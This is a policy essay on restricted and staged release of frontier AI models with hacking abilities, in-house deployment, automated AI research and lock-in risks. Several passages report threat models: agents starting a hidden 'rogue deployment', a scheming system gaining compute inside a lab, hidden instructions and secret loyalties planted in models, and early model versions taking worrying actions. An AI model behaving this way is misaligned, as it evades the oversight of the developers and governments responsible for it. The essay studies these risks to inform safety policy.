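The order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the stronger Mythos 5, even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

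On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Four days later, Anthropic announced that officials had relaxed the controls, and it restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

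Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government had requested the limit, although OpenAI judged that the strongest model, Sol, fell below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A US government testing centre ran further tests, and the Commerce Department then approved a public launch (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*). The public rollout began on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release, according to Quartz (2026).

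Google voluntarily limited access to Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program, which included more than 650 organisations according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google wanted to prevent misuse by hackers. The company said it was still strengthening its safeguards. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though only paying subscribers among consumers got access at first, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

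Thirteen days may be enough to fix a safeguard that blocks too much or too little, but it is far too short for defenders to repair the world's software. However, the public did not get the unrestricted abilities on day 13. Fairwind members received a version of Argon without the safeguards against hacking, while the version Google described for the public refuses requests that could help carry out cyberattacks.

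OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model, the first it rated "Critical" for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI would release the model broadly but keep the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. The company admitted that this would stop some legitimate work by defenders and the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

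So staged release has partly turned into permanent tiers, in which vetted users keep abilities that others never get. Defenders can then keep their advantage after the preview ends, but only while the public version's safeguards hold and nobody publishes a comparable open-weight model.

### Six or seven months to patch

*Open-weight models*, a tracker run by the research group Epoch AI, reported on 16 October that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such progress leaves little point in debating who should have access. But a gap of half a year still matters if defenders can fix enough vulnerabilities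 in that time.

If Epoch's six to seven months are counted from the Mythos announcement on 7 April, anyone could expect to be able to download a comparable model between early October and early November. The first partners therefore had a head start of six to seven months. The organisations that Anthropic invited in June had at most four to five months, and a security team that first got access through the October tiers had at most one.

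Other closed models arrived sooner. OpenAI reported on 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. If OpenAI had released it without safeguards, the head start would have lasted less than three months. Holding back a model gives a six-month head start only if the developer's closest rivals are also careful.

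Defenders can't spend the whole head start finding flaws, because fixes take time to reach users. Anthropic said in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the fix. The two stages take about two months. A flaw reported more than four or five months into the head start would probably still be open on many machines when the head start ended.

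The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75.

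Even if the maintainers made all 75 fixes in the six and a half weeks after the launch, they averaged only about 50 a month. At that pace, 3,900 fixes would take six and a half years. Finishing in six and a half months would require 600 a month, 12 times as many. The pace should have risen later, since many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count left out some unannounced fixes. But several maintainers said they were already overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down its reports.

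Companies that could fix their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix over 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free use of Mythos for Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use Mythos to write fixes as well as find flaws, but for volunteer projects, more money for people to check and install fixes would probably have improved safety more.

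Partial repairs protect people less than one might expect. Suppose a hospital relies on five programs, each with one serious flaw that would let an attacker in, and each flaw has an 80% chance of having been fixed. The chance that at least one is still open is 67%. If each flaw instead has a 95% chance of having been fixed, the chance that at least one is open is still 23%. But some attacks need several flaws in a row, and a single repair can stop them.

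Fixes can also help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, another open model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A project that publishes its fixes weeks before shipping them gives attackers those weeks to build exploits.

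Attacks did increase that autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of those breaches are thought to involve AI.

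The rise in attacks began five months after the Mythos announcement, within AISI's estimate of the gap. But the British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So they are poor evidence that attackers already had a model as capable as Mythos. Most of the victims would probably have gained more from basic precautions than from a place in Project Glasswing. Nobody knows how many attacks the early repairs prevented.

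### Who gets left out, and who chooses

By June, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations, while estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Protection is less unequal than access, because anyone who uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's repairs without using Mythos. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is a better reason to give an organisation early access than its size as a customer. Organisations that run their own unusual software, such as a small country's tax office, lose most because no partner will repair it for them.

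Each added partner also gives outsiders another way to get in. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. If each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during a restricted release, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners, 63% with 200 and 96% with 650. Such a leak is much less serious than a theft of the weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices, but an outsider could still find a lot of flaws in a week.

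When governments choose who gets access, they may favour some organisations unfairly. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders, including partners abroad. Officials restored Anthropic's more powerful model before the less powerful one, which is hard to explain by risk alone, although only selected organisations got it. Published criteria, such as how many people depend on an organisation and how well it protects its accounts, would let rejected applicants check whether officials had applied them fairly.

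Companies can benefit commercially from restricting access. According to Fortune (2026), some analysts dismissed limited releases as marketing to create hype around new models. A restricted programme can also bring in customers. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google offers Fairwind to a trusted group that includes Google Cloud customers, so a hospital that buys cloud services from another company may find it harder to get access.

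Outsiders confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities, so hype does not fully explain the Mythos case. AISI found that it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws with it as with an earlier Claude model. Google also ended its own restriction after 13 days, which would be unlikely if companies mainly wanted scarcity. Companies probably have a stronger commercial incentive to widen access too soon than to restrict it, since they earn little from customers they turn away.

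### Learning from small harms

OpenAI calls its gradual approach iterative deployment. Its defenders argue that nobody can work out in a laboratory how people will use, abuse or adapt to a new system, so society learns this only from contact with real systems. They also argue that if developers kept systems secret until they seemed perfect, the world would face a much larger change all at once.

Project Glasswing gives this argument some support. Anthropic says it had been warning about AI hacking for some time. Within seven weeks of the Mythos announcement, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had issued an update with over five times its usual number of fixes, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies seem to have responded more to a list of flaws in their own code than to the earlier warnings.

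Hacking suits this way of learning because most of the damage is repairable. A company can restore its files and fix the vulnerability. Yudkowsky and Soares object that superintelligence would be different. Engineers improve rockets by studying the ones that explode, but nobody could study a failure that killed everyone. Fixes that worked on weaker systems might also fail on the first system able to cause such a failure.

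How much staged release helps therefore depends on how often a dangerous system would cause a small, visible harm first. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, and the developer withdraws it for good at the first warning. If 90% of dangerous systems would give a warning at an early stage, the risk falls to 2%. If only 10% would, it falls to 18%. Misuse by ordinary criminals is probably closer to the 90% case, because clumsy attempts usually come before skilled ones. A system that behaved well until nobody could switch it off would be closer to the 10% case.

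Developers can still learn about misalignment from small harms. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but early versions had taken a few actions that worried the company's staff. Anthropic concluded that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. A developer that takes such a warning seriously would demand stronger evidence before the next release, even if it had fixed every fault in the last one.

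Limiting the number of users also does less to protect against harm when the danger is the system itself. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google's safety framework counts giving its models to trusted biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release. That makes sense if the main threat is a malicious customer, since the customers are few and Google has checked them. But a misaligned superintelligence could do its damage from inside any of those organisations, however trustworthy the staff. It could also start before any partner had access, once the developer's own employees began using it.

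## Should a developer use its strongest system in-house before others have it?

Employees usually start using a model well before anyone outside the company can. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Apollo Research, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. So a model the public has never heard of may already be writing code, running experiments and helping to build its successor.

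Some in-house use is unavoidable, because a developer has to run a system to test it. But the developer has to decide how much work to give the system, and for how long, before outsiders can use it or know about it. Apollo expects developers to face strong pressure to use it heavily. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, and a system that could do their job might be worth far more to the company than customers would pay for it. Keeping it in-house also stops rivals from using it to catch up. Apollo thinks companies may never release some of their most advanced systems.

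### How the feedback loop works

Researchers use their current model to write code, design experiments and analyse results. This helps them find better algorithms, which let them train a more capable model on the same chips. They then use that model in the next round of research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep speeding up without extra people or chips. They measure algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Let E be the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases the improvement that researchers make each year. It has two parts:

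E = (direct effect of A on research) + (effect of A on capability) × (effect of capability on research)

E is the sum of the direct effect, which is normally below 1 because ideas get harder to find, and the effect of the AI loop. A grows at an ever faster rate if E is above 1, but its growth slows if E is below 1, unless the company adds people or chips. If, for illustration, the direct effect is 0.4 and each of the two links in the AI loop is 0.7, then E is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.89, and progress slows. If both links strengthen to 0.8, E rises to 1.04, and progress speeds up by itself.

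The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Automating all AI research would not guarantee one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machines improve, or that chips or data might run short.

Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows. If a company always releases its models six months after its staff start using them, and progress doubles in speed, the public will be behind by as much progress as used to take a year.

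### How strong is the loop?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the speedup to AI. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old pace. METR's estimate of the overall speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models.

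According to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. His inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

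Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on what the company chooses to reveal.

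*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. The two versions are consistent, but it mattered how close the estimate was to two, because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at compressing two years of progress into one.

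In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results, which is one part of the loop. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Each run allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

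A model counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score with half the chip time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

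The tasks also suit AI unusually well. Each has a clear score that the model can check quickly, and none requires the model to decide which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also found no ideas new to the research literature in 540 of the models' submissions, but they found none in the human submissions either, so this result is better evidence about the tasks than about AI.

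In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop could not yet sustain itself. They calculated that for it to do so, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggested about 9%, though the figure was rising. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments to this model. With that addition, the loop would sustain itself in a fully automated lab across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would sustain itself across at most half the range. So Anthropic's pace may have doubled without the loop sustaining itself, because developers are still adding chips and people still direct the research.

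### What a developer gains by starting in-house

If a developer uses the system in-house first, its own employees encounter it before millions of strangers do. The developer can record everything the system does and switch it off without cutting off customers who rely on it. Criminals can't buy access. Safety researchers can study the real system, which produces Bostrom's safety windfall. The company can also start repairing software before attackers have a similar model. Apollo praises OpenAI for studying Voice Engine, a speech system, in-house for over a year before releasing it.

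These benefits depend on the developer watching the system closely, and in-house systems can be harder to control. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Employees may also let a system read private code, start training runs and change software that other AI systems depend on, which ordinary customers can't do. Apollo adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safeguards when they have no customers to reassure, and that AI may write code faster than people can review it.

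METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation of the most capable in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without humans knowing. A minimal one might do little harm, but a developer can't assume a system is contained just because customers can't reach it.

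The danger grows if the system is doing AI research. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a scheming system gains computing power and access as the company hands its research over to it. Employees could also plant hidden instructions in a model that persist as it helps train later ones. In either case, several generations of models could have the same problem before anyone outside the company saw the first.

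Keeping a model in-house protects its weights from theft no better than an ordinary commercial release does. If someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, they get abilities that nobody outside the company has prepared for, and the company can't easily warn people what to expect while keeping the model secret.

### When too few people have access

Limiting the number of users reduces misuse by outsiders but gives the remaining users more power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It considers AI that would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy.

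Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and those people can refuse. Leaders could remove this obstacle by replacing these people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to that person. As Davidson and colleagues explain, a few senior people could also have exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

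A developer that uses its strongest system in-house can easily keep it from others, but the danger depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the old pace, which is unlikely to let a company overpower a government. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same lead would equal two and a half years.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Apollo proposes that companies test systems for scheming before using them in-house and set rules on which employees may use a system and for what. A dedicated team and a separate board would supervise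 this. Companies would also tell selected government agencies what their in-house systems can do and prepare emergency plans with those agencies.

Sharing a system widely makes leaks more likely, but a developer could limit that risk and keep some oversight by letting more people inspect the system than use it. For example, a company could restrict use to 50 researchers while its board, an outside evaluator and a government agency examined the logs and test results. The inspectors wouldn't need the weights, and the researchers would find it harder to use the system for private ends. If only the chief executive and a few allies knew about the system, leaks might be less likely, but nobody else could stop that group from misusing it.

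### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to in-house use to some extent. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The table summarises Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis, which also covers a bill in the US Congress.

| Law or bill | Duties that reach in-house use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks, review them before "extensive" in-house use, send quarterly summaries and report critical incidents within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" and no independent check of the summaries |
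| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | The same gaps, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Manage serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents | No detailed report on a model unless the company puts it on the market |
| US federal bill | Give officials code, training data and weights on request | A ban on deployment without compliance that covers only outside release |

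The EU's law applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". It exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption shouldn't cover a company using AI to develop commercial models. That boundary is untested. The federal bill would let officials demand a great deal of information, but they would first have to know that a company had a system worth asking about.

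In both states, the developer can largely decide when testing has become extensive use and which changes to a model require new disclosures. Engineers may retrain an in-house model every day, and each change may look minor. Even quarterly reports can come too late, because a model can go from first use to launch between two of them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks of in-house use.

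Before Mythos Preview went into widespread in-house use, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. The model passed, but after staff began using it, Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes. It also discovered late in its evaluations that it had risked underestimating what its models could do.

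A day may be enough to catch an obviously destructive system, but not to find faults that emerge only over weeks of work. The arguments for starting in-house are good reasons to test a system and do safety research with it before release, but much weaker reasons to use it immediately to build a stronger one, because that speeds up the loop before anyone understands the system. Anthropic has since begun a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research, though none of the laws in the table requires this.

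## Which uses should come first, and which should wait?

Anthropic's 14-day trial bars staff from using a new model for capability research but lets them keep using it for other work. Developers and governments could likewise start with uses of transformative AI that protect people and postpone those that would be especially dangerous or hard to undo. For some dangers, this order matters more than the launch date. If defenders get a tool well before attackers do, it may make little difference whether they get it in 2028 or 2032.

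### Protection before danger

Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that governments could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, and with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps over their order. In biotechnology, for example, they could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying weapons.

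The order matters most when one technology can make another safer but not vice versa. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people build defences against self-replicating nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, would rather speed up good applications of AI than slow down bad ones, mainly because that is easier. A single team can build a useful tool without anyone's agreement, but if one company gives up a profitable technology, another can take it over. Speeding up an application might also speed up AI in general. They expect this effect to be very small for something like a negotiation tool, but would count it as a real drawback for tools that automate research.

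Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that companies will build the most profitable applications soon after they become possible. Outside effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. Useful steps include collecting training data, writing tests for developers to aim at, and persuading officials to adopt the tools.

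A short speed-up can matter a lot if it changes which capability arrives first. Suppose a dangerous capability and the defence against it are each equally likely to arrive at any time within the same period. Without extra work on the defence, it comes first half the time. The table shows how that chance rises if extra work makes the defence arrive earlier.

| Length of the period | 1 month sooner | 3 months sooner | 6 months sooner |
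|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | 72% | 88% |
| 2 years | 54% | 62% | 72% |
| 10 years | 51% | 52% | 55% |

The order of uses is easiest to change when AI is advancing quickly and many capabilities arrive close together. But a defence only works once people have installed it. If installation takes six months, a defensive tool that arrives three months before the attackers' version will be in place three months too late.

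### Five uses to bring forward

Finding and fixing software flaws has a good claim to come first, despite the risks. It protects hospitals, power grids and AI developers. Forethought points out that better information security would make it harder to steal advanced models, and harder for a rogue model to copy itself to outside computers. Preventing theft matters early because anyone who stole the weights could ignore every decision about which uses should wait. But a model that can find a flaw can often help someone exploit it, which is why Anthropic limited Project Glasswing to organisations with software to defend. Strong security could also help a small group keep a powerful system to itself.

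AI could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people buying the parts of a dangerous virus, and watch for the spread of new diseases. If infections double every five days, spotting an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it when a sixteenth as many people have been infected. AI for developing treatments is easier to misuse, since a model that can predict how a virus escapes the immune system could help design either a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Developers could offer screening and detection widely while limiting design tools to vetted laboratories. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), recommends defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and indoor lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light. These give an attacker very little help.

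Automated alignment research might reduce risk more than either, but it is the hardest to separate from a dangerous use. An AI that can run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments on making models more capable. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill calls the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability because it could set off a feedback loop.

Suppose that at today's pace alignment researchers need six more years and dangerous systems are four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, dangerous systems arrive in 16 months and the alignment results in two years, which is still too late. If AI speeds up only the alignment research, the results arrive two years before the dangerous systems. A developer that uses its best model for safety research therefore gains much less if it also uses the model to build the next one. Successful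 alignment is also dangerous, because a system that reliably obeys its owner would obey a dictator.

AI forecasting seems safer to promote early than AI that checks facts and arguments, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. Better forecasts could help governments see which dangers are coming, and a forecaster with a strong public record might help rivals agree on what to expect. The same forecasts would also help someone planning a coup. AI that checks facts and arguments could correct false beliefs. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief can probably also talk them into one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest models because users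 prefer them, though users also like to hear that they are right.

Rivals often fail to agree because they would have to reveal secrets or trust each other to comply. AI delegates could negotiate with full knowledge of both sides' secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. AI inspectors could check a weapons site or data centre without leaking what else they saw. In his Forethought note, MacAskill says tools for finding mutually beneficial deals are worth having even if an adversary has them.

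Tools that enforce agreements are more dangerous than tools that help parties reach them or check compliance, because a government that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, even one that would hurt its own people. Forethought worries that this power could start a race to extort opponents, or commit humanity to choices it isn't yet wise enough to make. Tools for negotiation and inspection could come early, while automatic enforcement waits until people know how to keep it limited and reversible.

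### Uses that are hard to undo

Some uses may need to wait even if the AI works as intended, because they could cause lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, put the army and police under that AI's control, and store copies of its weights in several places. It would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. Past regimes changed when rulers died, successors disagreed or soldiers refused orders, but a regime enforced this way need not change for any of those reasons.

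Autonomous weapons are a concern beyond their use in war, because once a ruler has an army of loyal robots, nobody may be able to disband it against the ruler's will. Defensive systems with a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles, raise this worry much less than a general-purpose force that could police a city. MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms for autonomous weapons are worth setting early because they may affect how large a drone army each country later builds.

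MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to start using AI advisers soon, since governments that can't use the best models will fall behind those they are supposed to regulate. Giving an AI authority to issue permits, direct police or spend money should wait until someone has decided, for instance, what it should do if a president's order seems to violate the constitution. A ministry can also take back a task from AI only while it still employs people who know how to do it, so it could keep enough staff to run each service by hand and test every year that they can.

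Claims on space resources could follow soon after an explosion in AI-driven industry. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the first company or country to build widely in space could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Beyond the solar system, star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first owners might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring broad international consent for missions to other stars, and adopting rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's. Postponing this use would do the least harm of the four. By Bostrom's reasoning in 2003, delaying the settlement of the universe by ten years would lose almost none of its value, and few people alive today would notice.

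The legal status of AI systems is much harder to postpone. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious, and companies have a financial reason to train theirs to deny it. If some can suffer, every year without protection could involve mistreatment on an enormous scale. But broad political rights could transfer power permanently. If each copy of an AI had one vote and the number of copies doubled every day, a single voter would become more than eight billion in 33 days. A reasonable order is to start with protections that are easy to provide, such as letting a system refuse or leave a distressing task, and to postpone votes. Property rights fall somewhere in between, since MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rights could reduce an AI's motive to seize power but might also give it the means.

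In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major laws on such questions should expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years. The founders of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force after another four. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date works less well when the law changes who decides on renewal. For example, if a law gave AI systems the vote for 20 years, they would take part in deciding whether to renew it.

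MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all of this to an aligned superintelligence, even though it would presumably give better answers, because people could seize power with weaker systems first and would then control the superintelligence. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of getting everything might accept a guaranteed 20% share, but it has no selfish reason to share once it has won. So governments may need to agree on rules for weapons and space long before anyone should build robot armies or launch ships to other stars.

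### Why survival may not be enough

These uses matter more if some futures in which humanity survives are much better than others, as MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the future that follows would be only 10% as good as the best achievable one. Removing all the risk would add a 20% chance of that future, a gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

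On these figures, raising the quality of the future from 10% to 11% of the maximum would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. Dividing the stars more fairly could therefore matter as much as greatly reducing transition risk.

MacAskill believes only a narrow range of possible futures would be good. A rich and peaceful society might still mistreat billions of conscious AI systems, or design its descendants never to question the morals of their time. Such a society might seem wonderful to people today but fall far short of what was possible.

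Comparing the value of survival with the value of improving the future depends on numbers that nobody can measure. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving, and the future after survival would be 50% as good as it could be, raising either figure to 100% would bring the same gain. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to working on the future's quality is that people may have no reliable way to improve the distant future. They know roughly how to stop a pandemic, but not what the best possible society looks like. He concludes only that improving the future is about as high a priority as surviving.

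The series also barely covers futures worse than extinction. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse told a reader that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, and did not consider them very unlikely. Including them strengthens the case for postponing irreversible uses, because a lock-in could then be worse than extinction.

### A long reflection

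If nobody knows what the best future is, humanity might first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to aim for. Ord and MacAskill called this the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a forum essay addressed to AI developers, similarly argues that once there is no immediate danger of anyone destroying the world with AI, humanity can do all the science it needs and weigh its options before committing itself.

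MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his broader idea of a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route. Such a society would face very little catastrophic risk, keep many options open, and make decisions in ways that let better arguments win.

A long reflection might be impossible to enforce. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks the agreement and does something irreversible, the agreement has a 37% chance of lasting a century. Lowering the yearly chance to 0.1% raises that to 90%. But if 20 governments and companies each have a 0.1% chance of breaking the agreement every year, the chance that it lasts a century falls to about 14%. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies would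 take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute, so a single defector could have an enormous effect.

Making the agreement easier to enforce creates a different danger, because whoever had the power to stop everyone else could also decide when the reflection was over. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. A government that took emergency powers to protect the reflection could do the same, while its citizens debated the good life without being able to act on their conclusions. Dividing enforcement among several countries would make this less likely, but would give more parties a chance to defect.

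How much people alive now would lose from a delay depends on which uses of AI are delayed. If medical uses waited a century, nearly everyone now alive would die before benefiting from them. But people could use AI for medicine throughout the period of reflection, and few living people would lose much if star travel and permanent constitutions waited.

Medicine could still contribute to lock-in. MacAskill lists immortality among the causes of lock-in because death has always limited how long one ruler can stay in power. He imagines Stalin living forever and filling the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Term limits and limits on inherited power would address that danger with far less harm than withholding treatment from billions of people.

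A full long reflection requires more central control than anyone should readily trust. Short bans on a few visible and irreversible acts, such as interstellar launches, would keep much of the benefit. Inspectors could verify compliance more easily, and a government could less easily use the bans as an excuse to control everything else.

### Can anyone confine a general-purpose system?

All of this assumes that people can limit a system to certain uses, but a model that writes software for a hospital can also write software for a drone. Even if a developer sells only medical and educational services, its own staff may be using the same model to build a stronger one.

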